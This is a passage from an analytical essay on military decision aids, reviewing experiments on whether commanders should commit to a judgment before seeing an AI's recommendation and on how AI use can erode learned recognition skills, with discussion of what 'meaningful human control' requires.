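- **Basis for assessment.** This listed the evidence that an aircraft was a threat, the evidence against, and what an officer would have to assume to accept either conclusion. An officer might see, for example, that calling the aircraft a threat meant assuming it carried a weapon, and could send a friendly aircraft to look.
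- **Response manager.** This showed the ship's preplanned actions as bars along a scale of distance, with the earliest and latest point at which each would work. A pointer marked the aircraft's position, and colours showed which actions the crew had already taken.

Eight expert teams then used the display in a simulator. Each team worked through four crowded and ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios, two with the new display beside their usual equipment and two with the usual equipment alone. The researchers varied the order and gave every team training and two practice runs.

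With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the important contacts early and midway through a scenario, as judged against a separate panel of experts. By the end there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft had become obvious. The teams were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats when they had the display. They talked less, mainly because they no longer had to ask each other for basic data such as an aircraft's speed or height.

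The display made no difference to how many aircraft the teams warned or illuminated with radar. The researchers suggest that officers with a clearer picture may have felt able to hold back from provocative steps. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The share of talk devoted to the important contacts did not change significantly either.

These are real gains for experienced officers in a demanding task, but the experiment doesn't show why they occurred. It compared the new display with older equipment that made the teams remember figures and work out trends in their heads. Clear labels and graphs might have helped regardless of the theory of decisions behind them, and the researchers could not measure what each part of the display contributed. The published comparison also had no condition in which an aid chose an action for the team, so it can't show that an aid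 that shows the situation is better than one that proposes an action. Nor did it have a condition in which the new display was deliberately wrong.

### What the officers used and what they didn't

Observers checked once a minute whether the captain and the tactical action officer were attending to the new display, and on average the officers were doing so in 66 per cent of the checks. Both mostly used the aircraft data summary, the track profile and the response manager.

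The last of these only partly counts as an aid that shows the situation. Each bar names an action to take, and Hutchins and colleagues describe the module as a mixture of command and status display. They wanted it to keep track of pending actions without reducing the officer to working through a checklist. Officers evidently had no general objection to a machine that prompted them to act. But these prompts were very different from an unfamiliar plan that arrives without reasons, because the actions came from their own ship's orders, which they already knew, and the pointer showed them why each was due.

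The module the officers rejected did part of the recognising for them. It compared an aircraft with typical threats and non-threats, and used coloured squares to show which of the aircraft's features fitted. Morrison and colleagues report that the module was "not well liked or used as had been intended", even though feature matching was the officers' own most common way of assessing a situation. They dropped it from the next version.

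Officers still found one use for it. They could move the cursor over a square to read details of an aircraft's radar signals without asking the operator who monitored them. They seem to have wanted the evidence and preferred to do the matching themselves. This agrees with a warning in *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997), which lists "pre-processed data" among the ways information technology can interfere with expertise. The squares may also have been poorly designed, since officers liked the track profile, which supported the same kind of matching.

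### When the advice is usually right

Most of these experiments gave people bad advice far more often than a good system would. A designer could fairly object that an aid that is right 99 times in 100 should not be judged by the one case it gets wrong.

The flight-planning results allow a rough calculation of what is at stake. On the second flight, a good suggestion kept four pilots in ten from losing eight minutes, an average saving of 3.2 minutes. On the third, a poor suggestion put three more pilots in ten on the dangerous route. If the computer gives *g* good suggestions for every poor one, and all its suggestions have effects of these sizes, the time saved for each extra pilot on the dangerous route is

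(*g* × 3.2) ÷ 0.3 minutes

With nine good suggestions for each poor one, the good ones save 96 minutes in total. With 99, they save about 17 and a half hours. An airline might well reject the machine even at the second ratio, because a flight between two growing thunderstorms could end in a crash. If the good suggestions saved lives and the poor ones wasted a few minutes, even a rather unreliable machine would be worth using by the same calculation.

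The calculation assumes that people check a reliable machine as carefully as an unreliable one, and they probably don't. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman tested this in 2007 with 18 people who had to match friendly units to enemy targets in a simulated command task. Reliable aids made them faster. When the aid was right 80 per cent of the time, its mistakes reduced accuracy more if it recommended a decision than if it only organised information. When it was right only 60 per cent of the time, mistakes by both kinds of aid reduced accuracy. The advantage of showing the situation appeared with the more reliable aid, which people had more reason to trust.

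If the same thing happened to the pilots, more of them would accept the rare poor route. If all ten took it instead of four, the 17 and a half hours would fall to about six. A more reliable machine would still be better overall, but by less than you would expect from its error rate.

Newer work has begun to combine the two kinds of aid. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) studied 32 professional pilots deciding where to divert a flight. They compared AI recommendations with what they call continuous support, which helps the pilot throughout the decision instead of only supplying an answer. Continuous support helped pilots reason forwards from the situation and consider matters beyond the system's limits. Pilots also decided faster when they had both continuous support and recommendations. An option may do less damage to an expert's understanding if the expert was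 already following the situation when it appeared.

Military developers are meanwhile building aids that generate far more options than any pilot saw. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish method for positioning a battalion's platoons. Sixteen platoons and 14 possible positions allow about 2 × 10¹⁸ arrangements. The software simulates an initial 256, then creates new ones by altering and combining the more successful. With ten platoons, it needs to examine only about 4,500 arrangements. It then groups similar ones so that a commander can look at a few distinct courses of action instead of thousands.

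The method has a weakness similar to that of the flight planner, which treated a forecast as fact. In the simulated battles, the enemy's platoons keep to fixed routes however the fighting goes, and the results don't account for terrain or weather. An arrangement can score well because the enemy drives into it. Schubert and colleagues evaluated the arrangements by simulation and didn't give them to commanders, so their work doesn't show whether an experienced officer would notice this problem. The pilots' results give some reason to doubt it. Every option on the screen rests on the same faulty assumption, so comparing the options would not reveal it.

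### How the prediction fared

Klein and colleagues were right that aids that propose options can make experts choose worse, but the experiments found this mainly when the advice was wrong. They were also right that aids that show the situation can help experienced officers under pressure, though these aids fail when people overlook information on the display or when that information is false. In the icing experiment, both kinds of aid helped or harmed depending on whether their information was accurate, and the kind of display mainly affected how much harm a mistake did.

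The claim that officers would ignore aids that suggest options has the least support. Ten of the airline pilots saw a computer's route only if they asked for one, and nine of them flew the computer's route on the first flight. Asked about the system, one pilot said of his colleagues, "You'd have to kill guys to get them off of it." In the icing experiment, pilots performed worse when the aid gave wrong commands, so they cannot simply have been ignoring them. On the simulated warship, officers heavily used the module that prompted actions and neglected one that interpreted the situation.

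Klein and colleagues may have concluded that officers disliked being advised when what they disliked was the work that the aids of the 1980s required. If so, officers will be less reluctant to use aids that are easier to use, and an army cannot count on that reluctance to protect them from a poor suggestion.

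## Whether deciding before seeing the machine's answer protects judgment

Airline pilots who saw the computer's route before looking for their own were more likely to fly it, even when it was poor. One possible remedy is to hide the computer's route until pilots have chosen their own. Researchers call this kind of design a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can accept an answer.

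### Two orders of work

In a machine-first sequence, the user sees the problem and the machine's answer together and then decides. In a commit-first sequence, the user records an answer, sees the machine's, and may then change it. With the second sequence, the commander at the river would have to enter "send the reserve north" before seeing any suggestion on the screen.

If a machine's first option displaces recognition, people who decide before seeing it should agree with the machine less often. They should also take longer, since they may have to decide twice. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict, because an independent first answer helps when the machine is wrong but can do harm when the machine is right and the user keeps a wrong answer.

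### The West Point experiment

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, studied future army officers who committed to an answer before seeing the machine's. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, out of 529 invited from a compulsory course. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. This comparison group was made up of everyone aged 25 or under with some university education in a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults.

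Each person had to say whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten timed rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds. People could see enough to be sure of the answer in the five easier rounds, but a feature was completely hidden in some of the harder ones.

After people answered, they received advice in most rounds. They were told it came from an AI or a human analyst, either thoroughly tested or still being tested. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. People could then keep or change their answer.

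| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
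| Changed answer when the adviser was "still being tested" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The third row is the most useful because it covers only the rounds in which people could be misled. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes towards it. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

The fourth row, which Kahn and colleagues label "algorithm aversion", meaning the refusal of good advice, almost certainly includes many cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds should have carried correct advice, so if all 229 cases in this row were refusals, cadets would have rejected correct advice nearly nine times in ten.

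The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, and hardly at all to whether it was a machine. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. It would be sensible in real work, but here the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, so heeding it could not improve anyone's answers. (Their summary tables also put the overall rate of switching about twice as high as their text does, though the cadets switch less in both.)

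They suggest that military education and training in AI made the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The public took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. The public also did barely better than guessing in the five practice rounds, and someone who is guessing has little reason to defend a first answer. Practice scores didn't predict who followed wrong advice, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

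Two limits matter more for commanders. The cadets were about 22 and not yet officers, so they lacked the long experience that recognition depends on. Everyone also answered before seeing the advice, so the study cannot show what happens when people see the advice first. It does show that committing to an answer first does not fully protect judgment, since some people abandoned an answer they could have verified by eye.

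### Experts in both orders

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) varied when experienced professionals saw the machine's answer. Their 19 veterinary radiologists had a median of nine years' experience. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, helped by an AI that marked any finding it rated at least 60 per cent likely. Eleven saw the AI's marks along with the X-ray, and eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing them.

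| | Machine first | Commit first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings, AI wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per X-ray | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |
| X-rays on which they found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

Overall accuracy is not very informative here because only about 7 per cent of the findings were present, so a radiologist who ticked "absent" every time would have scored about 93 per cent. The third and fourth rows are more useful. They fit the prediction that seeing the machine's answer first helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong, though with 19 people these differences are only suggestive.

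Taken at face value, they give a rough break-even point. If the AI is right in a share *r* of cases, the machine-first order produces more correct answers when

*r* × 2 > (1 − *r*) × 4

or when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. This one was right 94 per cent of the time over all findings, so the machine-first order had a small advantage. A commander has less reason to prefer it if an enemy is trying to fool the software, or if one bad order costs far more than one good order gains.

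Deciding before seeing the AI's answer took no longer, which surprised the researchers. One reason may be that the radiologists spent little time on the AI's answers once they had their own. They changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5 per cent of those on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI alone was more accurate than either group, so they missed some useful help by keeping to their own diagnoses.

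Radiologists who committed to a reading before seeing the AI's answer also seemed less inclined to doubt themselves. When they saw a critical finding that the AI had not marked, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first.

When findings needed urgent care, radiologists followed the AI's marks about equally often whether they saw them before or after making their own judgment, which is encouraging for commanders. This may be because they examined urgent findings more carefully whatever the screen showed. However, they knew that no dog's treatment depended on their answers.

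### A right answer that gives way

The radiologists held too firmly to their first answers. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 people without special training to read witness statements and rate three defendants' probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements.

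Of those who judged that case before seeing the AI's assessment, 66 per cent were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who gave their own judgment after seeing it. This strongly supports committing first as a way to protect the initial judgment, but the advantage shrank once the first group saw the wrong assessment too. When they had to confirm or modify it, 43 per cent were right, which was not significantly better than the machine-first group's 34 per cent at the same step.

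Of the 74 people who judged first, only ten ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 settled on "medium", so the wrong advice seems to have unsettled people more often than it persuaded them. A commander unsettled in the same way might split her reserve between two crossings. Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people and nine cases, and again judging first improved people's initial judgments but not their final ones. About three in ten people in each group correctly judged all three cases in which the AI was wrong. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, an experiment on spotting deepfakes, found that AI advice improved performance but its timing made no difference.

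*Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) reports the clearest gain in final answers. Its 130 participants were given two brain teasers, including the bat-and-ball puzzle. People with no AI got 33 per cent right, those who could consult an AI from the start got 49 per cent, and those who first had a chance to answer alone got 67 per cent.

The extra success probably came from using the machine more. People had to click to get its help, and those who had tried the puzzle first clicked about twice as often. Struggling with the puzzle may have shown them that they needed help. But the machine's advice was always right, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have used bad advice as readily.

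These lay people and the radiologists may have differed in how sure they felt. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the surer people had been of their own answer, the less likely they were to adopt the AI's, even after controlling for which answer was right. That analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people. If the result holds for commanders, a commit-first rule will protect the judgments they feel sure of, including mistaken ones.

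### What the extra step costs

Time pressure changes the comparison. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had people solve logic puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to sick aliens. About four times in ten, the AI recommended a worse or useless medicine instead of the best one. In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked either with or without on-screen timers.

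| | Machine first, no timer | Commit first, no timer | Machine first, timer | Commit first, timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per puzzle | 76 | 79 | 41 | 55 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Gave the AI's answer when it was not the best | 41% | 36% | 59% | 44% |

Without a timer, whether people answered before or after seeing the AI's answer made no significant difference to anything measured. With a timer, people who saw the AI's answer first copied far more of its poor recommendations. Committing to an answer first reduced this but added 14 seconds per puzzle. Accuracy stayed about the same, probably because people who committed first also rejected some good recommendations.

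How much a 14-second delay matters depends on the decision. The invented fire that doubles every minute would spread by about a third of a room in that time. A staff with until morning to decide would not notice the delay, but a crew defending a ship against a missile might not have 14 seconds. Swaroop and colleagues also found that some people consistently copied the AI's poor answers while others did not. Their exploratory results suggest slowing down only the people who consistently copy, and only on hard problems.

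Rejecting good advice may be a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgments, many of them by doctors. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34 per cent of the time. They kept their own correct answer in 80 per cent of cases where the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 77 per cent of the time, sticking to their own answers did more harm than good.

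Concern for one's image can make this worse. In an experiment reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people answered first and could then switch to advice they knew was 85 per cent accurate. When they had reason to worry about their image, they followed the advice less often and kept answers of their own that were right only about a quarter of the time. A commander who has just announced a plan to her staff could well be similarly reluctant to switch.

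Users may also come to resent the step or stop taking it seriously. The radiologists who committed first were less willing to use the AI in their daily work, although that difference could be due to chance. An officer in a hurry can type anything to unlock the screen. Talbert, who favours adding delays to some targeting decisions, warns of informal workarounds and "ritualized compliance". The experiments lasted a few hours at most, so they can't show how quickly a forced first answer becomes a formality.

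### Hiding the confidence, asking a second person, or criticising the plan

Talbert proposes a milder rule, in which the system shows its recommendation immediately but hides its confidence level until the analyst has recorded a judgment. The cadets' behaviour gives this some support, since they changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested.

The radiologists' results suggest that the AI's recommendation has more influence than the number beside it. Radiologists in the machine-first group reported 20 per cent of the unmarked findings that the AI rated 55 to 59 per cent likely, and 48 per cent of the marked findings that it rated 60 to 65 per cent likely. The ratings hardly differed, and the radiologists could see them in both cases, so most of the increase must have come from the mark, which Talbert's rule would leave in place.

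In another arrangement, a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer, so nobody has to judge the machine's advice. If they agree, that is the decision, and if not, a second person decides independently. Berger and colleagues simulated this from their data and found it 4.45 percentage points more accurate, on average, than giving one person the AI's advice. The second person was needed in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

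The method did about ten points better than advice when the AI was right and about twelve points worse when the AI was wrong. On those figures, it loses its advantage once the AI is wrong in nearly half of cases. It also accepts any answer the first person and the machine agree on, so if a feint deceived both, nobody else would check their answer. The method suits questions with two possible answers, such as whether a mole is cancerous, but two officers and a machine planning the same attack would rarely produce plans similar enough to count as agreement.

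A machine could instead criticise the commander's plan. Agudo and colleagues recommend something similar, in which the person judges first, the AI looks for errors in that judgment, and a third party settles any dispute. Corbett's prototype for small-unit leaders can already play out a plan the leader has entered. A machine used this way might warn that a culvert on the northern road won't hold tanks, without proposing somewhere else to send the reserve. The commander would keep her own option and the expectations that came with it.

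None of these experiments tested a critic that finds faults but offers no answer of its own. Such a critic would have drawbacks too. Someone would have to take the time to enter the plan in a form the software can use, and the software could find only the kinds of fault it models. False alarms would waste effort. One radiologist complained of "time searching for something" that turned out not to be there, and Agudo's participants show that a mistaken objection can make people doubt a sound judgment.

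What a commander commits to may matter as much as when she commits. Participants in the experiments gave only an answer, such as friend or enemy, or present or absent. At the river, the commander and the machine would both have answered "send the reserve north", and the match would have reassured her. Talbert proposes that an officer state in one sentence why a target meets the criteria before authorising a strike. If the river commander had also had to state what she expected to see next, she would have written "bridging trucks in the north by 5.30", and at 5.40 she would have had a reason to look south.

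## What happens to learned recognition, and what counts as the commander's judgment

A commander who writes "bridging trucks in the north by 5.30" before giving an order has a chance to catch a mistake that morning, and she also makes a prediction she can later check against events. Officers learn to recognise situations by having many such predictions corrected. If she approves a machine's plans instead, she may make fewer predictions of her own.

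### What approving a plan leaves her to practise

Officers build recognition by choosing an action, expecting a result and finding out where they were wrong. At the river, the commander without a decision aid did all three, and next time she will probably look for bridging trucks before concluding that a crossing is coming.

When the commander approved the machine's plan, she only had to say yes or no, without predicting what would happen. When the plan failed, she learned mainly that the software could be fooled. She had not weighed the signs herself, so she could not tell which ones she should have doubted. If the plan had worked, she would have learned even less. She could still learn from a machine's plan by working out why it was good, as students do with worked examples, but she would have to do this unprompted.

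Staff officers face a similar change. In the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) writes that staffs with AI-enabled systems spend less time assembling the picture of the battlefield and more time testing what it means. Today's officers learned what a sound picture looks like partly by assembling one themselves. Pfaff also cites an American corps whose fire support staff needed 20 people for work that had taken significantly more in the Iraq war. A smaller staff probably has fewer junior posts in which to learn.

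Medical researchers distinguish three kinds of harm to skill, a distinction that *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits to Berzin and Topol. Deskilling is the loss of an ability someone already has. Never-skilling is the failure to form one because the machine did the work that would have developed it. Mis-skilling is learning something false from the machine's mistakes. Never-skilling can affect veterans too, since even an experienced doctor may never have learned to recognise a particular illness.

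### Endoscopists working without their AI

The best-known evidence on experienced practitioners comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the software was on.

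The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations in the three months after. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it.

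There are other possible explanations, several of which Budzyń and colleagues raise themselves:

- **Workload.** Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and performed almost twice as many colonoscopies. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each search took.
- **Patients.** Those in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, although more of them were men, which would raise it.
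- **Chance.** The two centres with the highest rates at the start had the largest falls, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway.

The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that critics find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill, though doctors might have missed more small growths while still finding the obvious ones. More strangely, the detection rate with the software switched on was 25.3 per cent, lower than the same doctors had achieved without it a few months earlier. Either the workload or the patients had changed in a way that affected the rate, or relying on the software harmed these doctors' performance more than it helped.

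Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the finding as a "signal", meaning a result that suggests a hypothesis without establishing it. That seems right. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets out what would count as proof, which in simplified form is

λ = (quality of unaided decisions after using the aid) − (quality if the same people had never used it)

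A negative λ means deskilling. Nobody can observe the second term directly, so researchers need a comparable group who never had the aid. The Polish study compared doctors' results with their own earlier results, so anything else that changed that winter could look like an effect of AI.

### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had similar software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

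| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors neither benefited from the software nor got noticeably worse when it was removed. A lasting loss as large as the Polish one is therefore unlikely for them, although the trial would not have shown whether they missed very small growths.

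Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary, which would reassure a hospital that plans to withdraw its software. It is less reassuring for an army, because a commander whose network fails in battle may have been using the machine an hour earlier, which makes her more like the Polish doctors.

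The software in both studies showed doctors the situation by marking growths, and left the treatment to them. If the Polish result is real, this kind of aid, which Klein and colleagues preferred, can also weaken recognition.

In an invented example, a commander's own options are sound 90 per cent of the time. After years of working with a machine whose options are sound 95 per cent of the time, her own are sound only 70 per cent of the time, and she notices 40 per cent of the machine's unsound options. With the machine, she still gives a sound order about 96 per cent of the time. The army gains overall unless the machine is unavailable for more than about 24 per cent of decisions, but an enemy who can jam the network will try to do so when the decisions matter most.

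### Officers who never learn to do without

The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better with the software. But after it was removed, their results were about the same as at the start, once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. About 17 months had passed on average, so the software could have kept them from improving in that time. The lack of improvement could also be normal. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after their first 300 colonoscopies. Three of the seven doctors also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, which makes their results unreliable.

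Other work with beginners has had mixed results. *Brainrot* (2026) describes Shen and Tamkin's 52-person experiment, in which novice software engineers who had an AI assistant understood code less well and were worse at finding errors, especially if they used the assistant passively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once they no longer had it, though they may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

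Surgical trainees had the opposite result. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, they practised stitching a kidney wound with a surgical robot while a display showed them the path an expert would take. At the final assessment, without the display, they outperformed the control group on six key measures. They had made every stitch themselves, whereas a programmer can let the assistant write the code. A display that points out cues while a lieutenant makes the plan might therefore teach recognition, and one that supplies the plan might prevent the lieutenant from learning it. But stitching is a movement skill, and the ability to read an enemy may develop differently.

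Failure to develop a skill is also harder to detect than loss of one. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), deskilling is visible because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. A lieutenant who has always planned with a machine has no earlier result for comparison.

The military evidence is mostly prediction. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, expects that officers who relied on generative AI as students will be less able to challenge its output, but he says the question needs more study. Writers often cite aviation as a warning, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats it as a template for what might happen with AI, not as new evidence that it has happened. Nobody appears to have published before-and-after measurements of commanders like those made of the endoscopists.

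### Putting the practice back

The obvious remedy is to restore the practice that the machine displaced. In a tactical decision game, an officer gets a map and a short description of a situation, has a few minutes to give orders, and defends them to colleagues. Klein's ShadowBox method uses written scenarios that stop at several points. At each stop, trainees rank the possible actions or the most important cues and give their reasons, then compare their answers with an expert panel's.

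Both exercises make officers commit to an answer before anyone corrects them. They also provide many more cases than a career in command would. ShadowBox Training says it rarely explains the recognition model to trainees, because people improve by making decisions and reflecting on them, not by studying the theory. But its primer gives no figures for how much they improve.

The panel also sets the standard, so trainees learn to think like experts whether or not the experts are right. This matters most for judging what an enemy intends, because experts themselves get poor feedback on those judgments.

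Occasional practice may not be enough either. The Polish doctors still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without AI after it arrived, but their detection rate fell. If the software caused the fall, that much unaided practice did not prevent it. Mori told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

### What official wording requires

Armed forces usually promise that people will keep control but don't specify how much of the thinking those people must do. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which is about weapons rather than planning software, calls for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The JAPCC AI Handbook* (Chochtoulas and Nayyar, 2026), a guide from a NATO-accredited air power centre, says that AI's true power lies in supporting human decision-making, not replacing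 it. A NATO research group examined "meaningful human control" and explored how to balance human decisions with increasingly autonomous systems, according to GovCon Exec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems* (2026).

A strict reading of such phrases requires the commander to both assess the situation and form the option herself, while a lenient reading requires only that she understand the option, test it and be able to refuse it.

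The strict reading keeps the commander in practice and makes clear who is responsible. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the worry that soldiers who can blame their technological aides will take less care to avoid mistakes. But under the strict reading, much of ordinary command would not count as the commander's judgment. Generals regularly approve plans their staffs wrote, and few people would say those generals exercised no judgment.

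The lenient reading fits this practice, but to be able to refuse, the commander needs time, some grounds for doubt and something else to order, as well as a "reject" button. There is good evidence that soldiers do not simply approve whatever a screen shows. In *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting aid. They tended to resist its advice, especially when many civilians might be harmed, and explanations reduced that resistance. The study does not establish that they rejected the right recommendations.

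Seeing only one machine-made option does not by itself show that a commander has failed to judge, though critics sometimes argue that it does. The fireground officers seldom compared options either, and few people would conclude that they lacked judgment. The two cases differ in whose experience produced the option and in whether the commander has expectations that could reveal a mistake.

### Both readings at the river

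The river crossing can test the two readings if the commander handles the same order in four ways.

| What the commander does | Strict reading | Lenient reading | Would the quiet at 5.40 alert her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the situation and forms the plan herself | Judgment | Judgment | Yes |
| Checks the machine's route, finds no fault and approves | No judgment | Arguably judgment | No |
| Asks what the machine's plan assumes, notes what she should see by 5.30, then approves | No judgment | Judgment | Yes |
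| Forms her own plan, sees that the machine agrees and stops watching for the trucks | Judgment | Judgment | No |

The strict reading excludes the third commander, who would catch the feint, and includes the fourth, who would miss it. The lenient reading also includes the fourth, and whether it includes the second depends on what "understands" means. She understood the road and the fuel but had not asked why the plan sent the reserve north. A defender of the lenient reading could reasonably require her to understand that reason too, and to know what would show it to be false. With that requirement added, the lenient reading is a better guide to whether she can catch an error, though the strict reading is still a better guide to whether she is getting the practice she needs to catch the next one.

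Testing an option also has to involve more than checking that it feels familiar. Pfaff writes that when nobody can check a machine's plan in advance, people's trust in it depends almost entirely on how closely it matches human experience, which he warns can reinforce their biases. He gives the example of Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign in the American Civil War. Grant violated accepted principles by leaving his supply lines behind and crossing the Mississippi without a protected line of retreat, and Vicksburg fell. An officer who refused every unfamiliar plan would have refused this one. Pfaff concedes that it may have been a politically motivated gamble, so its success does not prove that the reasoning was good.

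Pfaff would divide the work differently, using a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle, has a right answer that more data can help find. A mystery, such as what the enemy intends, may not become clearer with more data. He gives machines a large part in solving puzzles and leaves commanders responsible for judging mysteries. At the river, the machine could then choose the road while the commander decided whether the northern advance was real.

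This is a sensible compromise between the two readings, but it leaves commanders with the kind of judgment that experience teaches least well. Machines are also unreliable at some puzzles. Pfaff says that one military planning assistant, Scale Donovan, cannot calculate terrain or movement rates and would guess them if asked. An experienced officer might notice a bad guess, which is another reason to preserve learned recognition.

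The rules may also have to differ between systems. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about military AI should address particular systems, because an objection to one often does not apply to another. Software that labels vehicles in photographs needs a different check from software that ranks plans.

It also matters whether the commander can take an order back. The river commander could halt her reserve on the road, but the captain of the *Vincennes* could not undo his order to fire if later events showed that the aircraft was not hostile. For an order like his, an expectation is useful only if it concerns something the crew can already see, such as whether the aircraft is climbing, and someone checks it before the captain fires.
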